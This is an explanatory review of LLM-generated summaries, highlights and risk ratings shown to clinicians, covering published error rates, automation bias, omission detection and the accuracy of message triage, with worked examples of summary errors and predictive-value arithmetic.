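# Clinician review of AI-generated risk predictions and summaries, and what providers should be told about their errors

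## What the clinician sees and is asked to check

Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a prompt, now write part of what clinicians read about their patients. Their output often appears on a clinician dashboard, a screen that gathers patient information for clinicians to review and act on. The output can be a summary, which condenses a record or conversation into a few lines; a highlight, which marks a passage of the source record as needing attention; or a risk prediction, which gives the patient's likelihood of coming to harm as a category, colour or number. Models make mistakes in all three, and the usual safeguard is a counter-check, in which the clinician reviews the output against the source record before acting on it.

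*Talk2Care* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that carries messages from older people at home to the staff who look after them, and shows the staff a summary, highlights and a risk prediction on one screen. The patient talks to an Amazon Echo Dot, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, asks follow-up questions. The team preferred it to GPT-4 for its speed. GPT-3.5 then turns the conversation into a structured summary, which appears in the middle of the clinic's dashboard. The raw conversation log is on the right, with the model's highlights in colour, and a coloured dot shows whether the patient's risk is low, moderate or high. The system is designed not to give medical advice, and the prototype was not connected to a real health record.

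### One message, from the patient to the nurse

In one test scenario, John, 72, had minor knee surgery two days ago. He feels well but has some pain, and he does not know which of his two painkillers to take. Emily, a postoperative nurse, has to follow up. Yang and colleagues print a conversation in which one of their older participants plays John, and a mistake could enter at many points in it.

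Errors can first enter when Amazon's Alexa service turns John's speech into text, and some participants in the study ran into recognition failures. Emily cannot find such an error by checking the log, because the log is that same transcript. If the software mishears the name of a drug, the wrong name is in the record she uses to check everything else. Some providers asked for audio recordings, but they wanted them for diagnosis.

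In the conversation, the model words the questions, following a protocol that researchers or providers have written. When the patient asks how to rate his pain, the assistant explains that 1 means no pain and 10 the worst imaginable, and he answers 2. A separate module repeats numbers back for confirmation, a common practice in healthcare, but its question describes 1 as mild pain. The patient confirms, so the 2 that Emily sees was given on one scale and confirmed on another. This slip is harmless at such a low level of pain, but the gaps in the questioning could matter more. The patient says that one painkiller is aspirin and the other a paste for the skin, and the assistant does not ask what the paste is. It also does not ask about bleeding, which one of the providers in the study wanted in the protocols for surgical patients. Emily can notice these omissions only if she already has the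 questions in mind.

Errors can also enter in the summary. Its prompt contains the patient's profile, the protocol, formatting instructions, the whole log and a worked example of a good summary. The model can omit or distort something from the log, or bring in something from elsewhere in the prompt. The worked example printed in the paper describes severe swelling after surgery with pain at level 2, and a line copied from it into John's summary would look plausible.

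The paper's other sample case contains a small distortion. Mary is 75 and has a cough and high blood pressure. In the conversation, she reports "cold or flu symptoms", a negative home test for COVID-19 and a fear that the test was wrong. In the sample summary, she asks a question that begins "I have COVID-19 symptoms, but my test was negative." Her suspicion now appears as a description of her symptoms, written as if in her own words. This may make no difference to her care, but someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that the wording had changed.

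Another prompt tells the model to return the patient's important quotes, which the dashboard highlights in the log. The danger is that a clinician will miss what isn't highlighted. If the model picks out the pain score but not the paste, Emily will probably overlook the paste too, even with the full log open.

Another prompt generates the risk dot by asking for a risk level and the reasoning behind it. A wrong rating can do harm before any counter-check begins, since a message rated falsely low may wait while Emily opens others. Yang and colleagues warn that a wrong severity level could bias the provider's priorities.

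Finally, Emily reads what she has time to read, chooses a follow-up action or writes a note, and marks the session as done. She may let an error through or reject something that was right. Agreement between the summary, the highlights and the dot should not reassure her, because all three are based on the same transcript, and one misheard word can cause errors in all of them.

### What the provider study measured

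Nine providers tried the dashboard: five physicians, two nurse practitioners, a dentist and a clinical research assistant. They worked through John's and Mary's cases in sessions of 25 to 30 minutes. For each case, they recommended next steps based on an ordinary patient message, then again with the dashboard, which the researchers had filled with invented patient information.

The nine providers liked the dashboard, giving it 85.8 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire. They rated its mental demand at 2.2 out of 7, their frustration at 1.1, and the system's reliability at 4.1 out of 5. Five said it could help them decide which patients to deal with first.

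The 4.1 reflects the impression nine people formed of two invented cases in half an hour, probably influenced a good deal by how plausible the screen looked. Yang and colleagues acknowledge among the paper's limitations that they did not measure the quality of the summaries or the accuracy of the risk predictions. They also do not describe any deliberate errors for the participants to find. The workload scores have a weakness too, because the providers had already thought about each case once before they saw it on the dashboard.

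The same people also had doubts. In interviews before the system existed, providers raised the risks of misinterpretation and of bias in the model. After using it, some wanted to edit the content and correct errors. One said that the point where "the human component comes in" was what kept things from slipping past, but the study did not test this.

In response to concerns about reliability, Yang and colleagues call the human counter-check a crucial step in the workflow and say providers should be told about the potential risks of LLM results. They also suggest using a second AI agent to check the first, having the system flag uncertain cases for human attention, and giving patients access to the transcripts and outputs.

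Their reply combines two separate claims. The first is about whether people can detect errors, such as whether a nurse with the log in front of her will find the wrong line in the summary. Researchers can test that by planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers correct. The second is about what people should be told, and nobody can tell Emily anything specific until someone has measured how often the model fails and in what way. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. Emily might know exactly how often such summaries misstate a drug and still miss the misstatement on her screen at the end of a shift. Even if she caught every error unaided, she would have a fair claim to know how the tool fails, because she answers for the decision.

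### Where clinicians meet such outputs in 2026

Talk2Care was a prototype, but summaries of its general kind are now routine. The largest deployment considered here is Epic's, which has 43.7% of the acute-care market for electronic health records. *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports that more than 300 health systems were using Epic's AI summaries for clinicians and nurses in August 2026. Epic said its chart-summary feature was used over 16 million times in February, nearly three times the figure for the previous November. These are Epic's own counts, and they don't measure how carefully anyone reads the summaries.

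Other suppliers have followed. Oracle (2026) added chart summaries to its clinical assistant in August, leaving clinicians responsible for reviewing, editing and signing all documentation. Duke Health in North Carolina built its own tool, Scout, which reads a patient's entire record and writes a summary in one to three minutes. In July, Duke opened it to every physician and advanced practice provider who completes the training, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health’s answer to EHR information overload*. In September, OpenAI launched a link between ChatGPT and the Epic record, with UCSF Health as a pilot partner, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside Epic that 1,028 people used over five months at a European university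 hospital. Summarization was among the most common tasks in its pilot.

Risk predictions have been on clinicians' screens for longer, but mostly from models that aren't generative. The federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within the health record in 2024, a figure that covers machine-learning models that forecast outcomes such as readmission. Generative models that forecast a patient's course are not yet in ordinary use. Epic has one, Curiosity, which learns from patient charts. Fierce Healthcare reports that twenty organizations are working to validate it before a planned release within Epic's record software in March 2027.

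Among tools already in use, those most similar to Talk2Care's dot sort patients' messages. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes one at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group that puts messages in order of priority. DIHI, the Duke health system's innovation institute, reports that software there labels each message to an endocrinology team with a predicted category, which the triage nurse sees before opening the message. A category such as a request for an appointment is a more modest output than a risk rating, but the nurse sees it at the same point, and it can influence what she reads first.

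### How much weight the counter-check can bear

There are good reasons to have a clinician make the final check. Emily may have met John, and she can look up what the surgeon told him and phone to ask what the paste is. None of that information was in the model's prompt. She is also professionally responsible for what happens next, which gives her a reason to care whether the summary is right. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reports that Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, made a broader version of this case to customers in August, crediting people with judgment, common sense and intuition, and AI with finding patterns in huge sets of data. Duke's chief digital officer, Jeffrey Ferranti, told Becker's Hospital Review that the treating provider must validate what Scout produces and make the ultimate decision.

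The check in Talk2Care is also quick, because John's conversation runs to fewer than twenty turns and Emily could read all of it in a minute or two. But Ferranti describes hospital records thousands of pages long, and a clinician who compared a summary with all of that would lose the time the summary was supposed to save. Scout links each claim to its source for this reason, but a clinician with a full list of patients will follow only some of the links and so check only some of the claims.

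The main doubt is whether clinicians can review AI output reliably. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" and points out that this arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Research on automation has found that people tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, and that their attention can decline over time when errors are rare. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. AHRQ associates this bias particularly with time pressure and heavy workload, the same conditions that make clinics want such tools. One provider whom Yang and colleagues interviewed described her profession as "understaffed and overworked".

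If this is right, Emily would meet fewer errors as the model improved but would be less ready for each one. Fewer errors might still reach patients overall, but her performance in reviewing a poor model would not be a guide to her performance with a good one. Being responsible for the outcome gives her a motive to look for errors, but it doesn't solve the problem, because motivated people also have lapses of attention.

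Data from routine use cannot easily show how carefully clinicians check AI drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence’s AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade* reports that staff at Providence, a system of 51 hospitals, accepted 84% of AI drafts across 14 Epic workflows in the first week after an upgrade. Either good drafts or light checking would produce a figure like that. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain calls it incorrect for a clinician to use every drafted reply to patients unedited, and equally incorrect to use none. Yuksel found that users of the European assistant sent less feedback after the hospital-wide launch than during the pilot. They may have kept checking as before and only reported less, but a hospital that relies on staff to report errors would not know whether they had.

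Clinicians also seem to get little preparation for this task. *AI Insights from the Arch Collaborative 2026* (Anderson, Beyer and Blauer, 2026) reports on a survey of clinicians at organizations that use Epic. HLTH's *AI Adoption at Epic Health Systems Improves EHR User Experience* (2026) puts the number of organizations at twelve. Nurses mainly used the AI tools to summarize shifts and patient stays. Fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who had adopted AI tools agreed that they had been adequately trained to manage AI-generated content, according to *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026).

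## How generated summaries and highlights go wrong

Training for this task would have to begin with the kinds of mistakes to expect. A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the source supports. An inaccuracy misreports something in the source. An omission is clinically relevant information in the source that the summary leaves out. Many researchers call fabrications hallucinations, and some use that word more broadly. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something to it. Intrinsic hallucinations roughly correspond to inaccuracies, and extrinsic ones to fabrications.

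### An invented record and its summary

Suppose a woman of 68 spends three nights in hospital with pneumonia. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and her antibiotic can strengthen its effect. Her doctors watch for this with the INR, a blood test whose result rises as the blood clots more slowly. The staff write four notes:

- Monday, admission: Pneumonia, right lower lobe. Atrial fibrillation, takes warfarin 5 mg daily. Start levofloxacin.
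- Tuesday, CT report: Right lower lobe pneumonia. Also a 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe. Repeat CT in three months.
- Wednesday, progress: Fever gone. INR 4.1, no bleeding. No warfarin tonight.
- Thursday, discharge: Home today. Restart warfarin at 4 mg. Check INR on Monday.

A model turns them into this summary:

> The patient is a 68-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and right lower lobe pneumonia. Blood cultures were negative, and her fever resolved on levofloxacin. Her INR rose to 4.1, so the team withheld warfarin for one night and restarted it at 5 mg. An INR check is due Monday.

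The blood cultures are fabricated; no note mentions them. A reviewer who doubts the sentence can search the record for "culture" and find nothing. In a longer record she would also have to try other words, and an empty search would show only that the result was not in the notes she searched. She also needs a reason to doubt the sentence, which looks ordinary because doctors often take blood cultures in pneumonia.

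The warfarin dose is an inaccuracy, and searching the notes for it can mislead the clinician. If she searches for "5 mg", she finds it in Monday's note, which seems to confirm the summary. To catch the error, she has to read Thursday's note and see that it replaces Monday's. Otherwise the patient may go home on the dose that the doctors meant to cut.

The summary omits the nodule, so the reviewer could verify every sentence without learning that the patient needs another scan. She will notice the omission only if she reads the CT report or already knows about the nodule.

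*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for omissions in summaries. For each sentence in the record, the program estimates how likely a clinician would be to include its content in a summary. It keeps the highest-ranked sentences (100 in the experiments), and a second model checks whether the summary covers each one. Those it doesn't cover become candidate omissions. A person looking for omissions has to make the same two judgments, about importance and coverage, for the whole record. The 5,000 hospital admissions in the study contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 each. Someone checking for fabrications can instead start from the few sentences of the summary.

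Real errors are often less clear-cut than invented ones. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) gives an example from a simulated primary care record. The AI summary reported a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The dose was increased, but not for that reason. The patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would have shown worsening control. A reviewer who searched the record for the dose change would have found it and might not have checked the reason.

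Generated summaries seem particularly prone to losing small qualifying words. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) substituted terms in radiology reports and checked whether the models' summaries reflected the change. GPT-5-mini missed 8.1% of the changes to disease terms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 11.7%. When the changed word was "suspicious", GPT-5-mini missed 24 of 46 changes and Claude missed 27. These summaries were deliberately simplified for patients, so the rates may be lower in summaries for clinicians. A reviewer who checks only that the summary names the right disease would miss this kind of error.

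### Counts from blinded review

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), is one of the more careful counts of errors in generated summaries. Researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days, using the notes from each stay. Twenty-two physicians compared these narratives with those the patients' own physicians had written, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 22, all hospitalists (physicians who look after inpatients), also checked both versions for errors against the notes, with two reviewers for each stay.

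The model's narratives contained an average of 2.91 errors and the physicians' 1.82. Omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. The physicians had slightly more fabrications than the model, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the physicians' statements counted as fabrications may have been true, because a physician can learn something at the bedside that no earlier note records. Reviewers who checked only against the notes would count that as a fabrication.

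Newer models show much the same pattern in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), which compares ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. The table gives the average number of errors per document in the two studies.

| Writer and document | Inaccuracies | Omissions | Fabrications | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, discharge narrative | 0.93 | 1.75 | 0.23 | 2.91 |
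| Physicians, discharge narrative | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.1, ward-round record | 0.62 | 1.45 | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, ward-round record | 0.68 | 1.62 | 0.26 | 2.56 |
| Physicians, ward-round record | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 1.38 |

Most of the errors in the UCSF study were minor. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means potential distress or inconvenience, the model's errors averaged 1.35 and the physicians' averaged 1.34. Six of the model's errors scored 4 or more, which means potential for permanent harm. Five of those six were omissions, the hardest kind of error to find, as were all five of the physicians' errors at that level. The study left out the longest sets of notes because they would not have fitted into the model first planned for it, and the error rate on those could well be higher.

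Quality ratings can still favor LLM summaries over physicians'. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* (2025), 21 emergency physicians at UCSF compared one-line summaries of 99 visits without knowing which ones the LLM had written. They rated the LLM's summaries higher for accuracy (4.18 out of 5 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical utility (3.88 against 3.21). They preferred the LLM's summary in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%.

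This need not conflict with the discharge study. An emergency physician writes a one-line summary under pressure, and a model that draws on notes from several earlier visits may well do it better. But an average accuracy rating doesn't show how many errors the summaries contain or how serious they are. A score of 4.18 could come from summaries with small flaws throughout, or from excellent ones mixed with a few that contain a dangerous mistake. In the discharge study, overall quality was almost equal, at 3.67 for the model and 3.77 for the physicians, even though the model made 60% more errors. The amount of editing is an equally indirect measure of errors. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* found that physicians changed less of the model's text than of their colleagues' text, but the model's text did not necessarily contain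 fewer errors.

### Counts from clinicians at work

Stanford researchers tested MedAgentBrief, a summary tool that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in ordinary use. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the tool drafted a summary from the patient's admission history and latest note, revised it against the other notes in date order, then cross-checked it and added citations. Eleven hospitalists on one unit received new drafts every day from August to October 2025 and could use or ignore them. They used AI content in 219 of 384 discharges.

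In results published in May 2026, the hospitalists gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. These figures include only the errors that physicians noticed and reported. Eighty-eight of the reports concerned summaries the physicians had used, and only 12 concerned the 165 discharges in which they had used none of the AI text. If physicians left some drafts unused because of their poor quality, the feedback underrepresents the worst drafts.

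Much of the missing content concerned stable chronic conditions or uncertainty about the diagnosis. TechTarget quotes the researchers as writing that the omissions were "identifiable during physician review". But the count included only omissions that physicians had identified during review, so this was bound to be true, and it is no evidence about any they missed.

Lin and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize hospital stays. They gave two board-certified clinicians lists of candidate omissions for 25 summaries, along with the notes. Among the candidates from *OmitEHR*, at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. By comparison, three-quarters of the reports in the Stanford pilot mentioned no omissions.

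The two results are not directly comparable. MedAgentBrief had extra checking steps, and Lin and colleagues counted an omission if a single clinician judged it to be one. Each candidate omission also came with a short LLM-written explanation, which may have made it seem more important. Even so, omissions that the hospitalists did not notice probably account for some of the gap.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* overstates how many summaries in the pilot had potential for mild harm. It reports that physicians rated 88 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, 21 as having potential for mild harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm, which adds up to 110 ratings for 100 summaries. The researchers' own breakdown has nine summaries unlikely to cause mild harm, one likely to and one extremely likely to. The figure for mild harm should be 11,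 which brings the total to 100.

The summary with the moderate harm rating mentioned that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that a nine-day course of treatment was already complete. The oral antibiotics were preventive, given because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily have concluded that the patient still had the original infection. Two independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so harm ratings can vary by reviewer.

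Omissions were also the main complaint about an early version of Epic's chart summary. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego on 147 summaries in August and September 2024. Forty-six comments were about missing information and five were about hallucinations.

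Some of the gaps arose because the tool, which used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, could handle only 8,192 tokens, the small units of text that models process. One physician complained that this left room for just two notes. Newer models can take in far more text, which should help, but it won't fix everything, because the physicians also found that the tool left out facts from notes it had been given.

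One of the five hallucinations concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The paper's table of comments lists the stenosis as severe in a cardiology note and moderate in the summary, but Kahl and colleagues reverse the two in their discussion. Either way, the summary misreported a recorded finding, so the error was an inaccuracy rather than a fabrication.

### Why published rates differ

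Published rates of fabrication range from below 2% to above 40%, partly because some studies count the sentences that contain fabrications and others count the summaries that do. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in generated notes. They found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of the fabrications significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-4 in which 42% of emergency department summaries contained fabrications.

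A fabrication rate of 1.47% across 12,999 sentences is about 191 fabricated sentences. Kahl and colleagues report that the same work covered 450 notes, so there were about two fabrications for every five notes. The two rates look nearly thirty times apart but may describe similar amounts of fabrication. Clinicians read whole summaries, so a rate per summary gives them a better idea of what to expect.

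Error counts also depend on how strictly suspected errors are checked. *One note in three* (2026) covers three AI scribes, tools that draft notes from consultations. A panel tried to refute each suspected error before counting it. The panel upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Had it upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class of error. Clinical notes are repetitive, so a fact that seems to be missing may appear elsewhere in the note. This is a reason for some caution about the high omission counts in other studies.

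Clinicians can agree quite well about omissions when they examine a record one sentence at a time. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians who labelled omissions in summaries of hospital stays reached an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of clinicians scored between 0.44 and 0.80 on fabrications, depending on the dataset, but these scores are unstable because there were so few fabrications. The agreement on omissions suggests that recognizing one is not especially hard once a clinician has the relevant sentence in front of her, and that the difficulty is finding that sentence.

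Bednarczyk et al. (2026), in *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models*, reviewed 32 studies of clinical summaries. Half of the studies analysed errors, but their definitions and methods varied widely, and only one explicitly analysed the risk to patients.

### Models of 2026

Most of the available evidence on models released in 2026 comes from benchmarks. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) tested ten models on the records of invented patients, comparing each summary with a list of findings it should contain. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.55. The next-best large commercial models were Gemini 3.1, at 0.50, and GPT 5.3, at 0.49. Park and colleagues conclude that even the best model misses roughly half of the clinically relevant findings.

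However, seven physicians did the same task for 13 of the patients and scored an average of 0.05. They probably didn't miss nearly everything important, but wrote short summaries when longer ones score higher on the checklist. The result shows how much of a long checklist a model covers, not the share of important facts missing from an ordinary summary.

Newer models still fabricate information. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), models extract information from Indian outpatient prescriptions. The average number of fabrications per run was 2.95 for GPT-5.6, 3.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.69 for Claude Opus 5. Many were wrong guesses at a drug's generic name, which the prescriptions do not print. These rates don't carry over to chart summaries, which are a different task. But a summary template can also lead a model to guess if it has a heading for something the record never mentions.

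### When the wording changes the answer

A clinician can also ask a model questions about a patient's record, and the answers may depend on how she words them. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, using 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. They asked each question in two wordings with the same meaning. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly in the first wording.

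An oncologist reviewed the answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and found 48 clinically significant errors, or 2.9% of all answers. In 16 cases, 0.96% of the total, one wording of the input produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error. The researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input, so chance did not cause these differences.

Asking the question again in different words would expose some errors, but not most. At best, the second wording would have given the right answer in about a third of the 48 serious cases. In the rest, the clinician would have had two wrong answers and might have taken any agreement between them as confirmation.

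The test was also easier for the model than clinical use would be. The prompt included the possible answers. The oncologist who wrote the answer key had labelled the records twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% of questions on which her two answers differed. Those questions were probably among the harder ones.

Clinicians usually cannot reword the prompt that produces an automatic summary. The Epic tool that Kahl and colleagues tested used one fixed prompt for every site and specialty, so ward staff would not know if a different prompt would have brought the nodule into the summary.

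### Highlights

Highlights fail differently from summaries because they mark text already in the record. As long as the software marks the exact words, it cannot fabricate anything, but it can mark a passage that does not matter, which wastes a little of the reader's time, or leave an important passage unmarked.

A hurried reader may overlook a passage that a tool leaves unhighlighted, even though it is still on the screen, unlike a passage omitted from a summary. If a tool highlighted the INR of 4.1 and the new warfarin dose in the invented record but not the CT report, it could be worse for this patient than no highlighter, because without highlights a nurse might have skimmed all four notes and noticed the nodule.

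Few studies seem to have measured the accuracy of highlights directly, so the closest evidence comes from related tasks. Park and colleagues gave models a diagnosis and asked them to rank passages from the patient's record by their relevance to it. Between 74% and 83% of the top five passages were relevant, depending on the model, compared with 89% for physicians on a small subset of the patients. The models were told which diagnosis to look for, an advantage that a tool marking whatever needs attention would not have.

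These percentages also don't measure how many relevant passages the highlights miss. One patient in the benchmark has 34 sections in his record, and 13 are highly relevant to the diagnosis being considered. Five correct highlights would still leave eight of those 13 unmarked.

*OmitEHR* suggests the same problem on a larger scale. Its test admissions averaged about 595 sentences, and about 220 of these had content that was reflected at least indirectly in the clinician's own summary. A tool that marked 100 sentences could cover less than half of those 220, even if it chose perfectly. It would miss a smaller share of the facts, because hospital notes are repetitive and a fact in an unmarked sentence may also appear in a marked one. But the CT report's line about the nodule might be the only mention of it.

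Lin and colleagues found that a model trained on clinicians' past summaries was better than an LLM given only a prompt at predicting which sentences clinicians would use. Talk2Care's highlights came from a prompted LLM. But a model trained on past summaries will also learn to leave out what clinicians habitually omitted.

Complaints from users are unlikely to correct this. A nurse can see that a highlighted passage is irrelevant and may report it, but she can't notice that an important passage was not highlighted unless she reads the whole record. Developers who respond to such complaints will tend to make the tool highlight fewer passages, and it will then miss more important ones.

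## How model risk predictions go wrong

Clinicians can check a summary against the patient's record, but the record cannot settle whether a risk prediction is right, because the prediction concerns something that has not happened yet. Two risk ratings can also look alike on a dashboard even though very different procedures produced them.

### Fitted scores and prompted ratings

To build a fitted score, developers collect records of past patients with known outcomes. An algorithm then sets the weight of each item, such as age, heart rate or a blood result, so that the predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. The software applies the resulting formula to a new patient's values, and the same values always give the same score.

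To get a prompted rating, a developer writes an instruction and an LLM answers it, with no need for data on past outcomes. One such prompt, printed in *TRIAGE* (2026), lists the features of a patient in intensive care, asks for the probability that the patient will die in hospital, and tells the model to reply with a single number between 0 and 1. The model generates that number as a likely continuation of the prompt, as it does any other text, rather than by counting deaths among similar patients. It has learned from its training text which findings are dangerous, so sicker patients may well get higher numbers, but nothing in the procedure ensures that 15% of patients rated 0.15 will die.

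Some developers ask the model a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, instead of asking it to write the risk as a number. This gives a finer scale, but it measures how likely the model is to answer "yes", which may not match how often the event occurs. Developers can check this only by comparing the predictions with outcomes in real patients.

Talk2Care's three risk levels are even harder to check than a numerical prediction. To test whether "moderate" is accurate, someone must first decide what share of patients rated moderate would be expected to come to harm, and within what time.

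The model's written reason for a risk level does not help a clinician much in judging whether the level is accurate. Suppose the model rated John low because his pain was mild and he felt well two days after minor surgery. Emily could confirm both facts in the log, but she still would not know how often patients like John develop a complication, and the assistant never asked him about bleeding. The reason can influence the rating only if the model writes it first, and even then, nobody has compared either with what happened to earlier patients.

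### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose that a tool flags some messages as urgent and rates the rest as low risk. Three of the usual measures are simple fractions:

- Sensitivity = urgent messages flagged ÷ all urgent messages
- Specificity = non-urgent messages rated low ÷ all non-urgent messages
- Positive predictive value = urgent messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

Calibration applies to tools that give a probability. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) defines it by example: among patients given a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the event. As a formula, this is P(event | predicted risk = p) = p for every p the tool gives.

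A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are urgent. Its model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Rated low | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 16 ÷ 114, or 14%, so about six flags in seven are false alarms. This follows mostly from how rare urgent messages are. If 200 of the 1,000 were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 67%. The general formula, with prevalence as the share of messages that are urgent, is:

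Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A figure measured in an emergency department therefore does not apply to a clinic's inbox. Overall accuracy is even less useful. The model rates 898 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but a program that rated every message low would get 980 right and miss every urgent one.

False alarms are easier for the reviewer to correct than misses. A false alarm takes her a few minutes, and she will usually recognize it when she opens the message. To correct the misses, she has to find 4 urgent messages among the 886 that the model labelled low, about one in 220, so nearly every low-rated message she opens will be correctly labelled.

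The label may also affect when she opens each message. Suppose she reads the flagged messages first and then the others in the order they arrived. The 16 urgent messages that the model flagged would be about 58th in the queue on average, and the 4 that it missed would be about 558th. Without the model, all 20 would be about 500th on average. At a minute per message, she would need more than nine hours to reach the average missed one, and she might not reach it that day if she stopped at the end of her shift.

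### Ratings of real patient messages

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest real test of this task. It used 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message without seeing any model's answer, and 165 messages (8.2%) had a hazard according to the final labels. The researchers told the LLMs to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt. They also tested models fitted to physician-labelled messages from the same service, including a logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

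| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Flagged per 1,000 | Hazards missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 86.3% | 17.4% | 153 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 87.1% | 17.1% | 143 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 99.5% | 23.1% | 7 | 81 |
| XGBoost (fitted) | 42.4% | 72.4% | 12.1% | 289 | 48 |
| Logistic regression (fitted) | 97.0% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 913 | 3 |

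GPT-5.5 found the most hazards of the three LLMs but missed 112 of the 165. Of the messages it did not flag, 6.6% contained a hazard, compared with 8.2% of all messages. A nurse who knew this would have almost as much reason to read an unflagged message as one that had not been screened by a model.

The fitted models were hardly better. XGBoost found more hazards than GPT-5.5 but flagged nearly twice as many messages. The logistic regression found almost all the hazards by flagging nine messages in ten. With a different threshold, it found 85.5% of them while flagging 729 messages per 1,000. No tool or combination of tools reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. The fitted models had only 570 labelled messages to learn from, and the messages averaged 28 words, so any model may have had little information to use.

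The LLMs did far better on 41 scenarios written by physicians, 27 of which contained a hazard. Claude found 81.5% of those hazards and GPT-5.5 found 85.2%. When the researchers added similar labelled messages to the prompt, both models found every hazard in the physicians' scenarios, but their sensitivity on the real messages fell to 21.8% for Claude and 26.1% for GPT-5.5. The real messages were more colloquial, which may partly explain the difference. A hospital that tested either model only on physician-written scenarios would have greatly overestimated its sensitivity on real messages.

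Agreement between tools was not very reassuring either. Basu and colleagues ran 13 tools, and 244 messages were flagged by only one tool or none. Ten of those messages (4.1%) contained a hazard.

The test was harsh in that each model saw only a single message and could not ask a question or open the patient's record. Talk2Care's model rates a whole conversation, which should give it more information. The patients also used emergency departments unusually often, so the rates may differ for other patients. The LLMs returned a flag without a probability, so the study could not measure their calibration.

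### Good ranking and bad percentages

Studies that obtain probabilities from LLMs often find that a model ranks patients in roughly the right order but gets the size of the risk badly wrong. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not measure whether the percentages are right, so halving every prediction would leave it unchanged.

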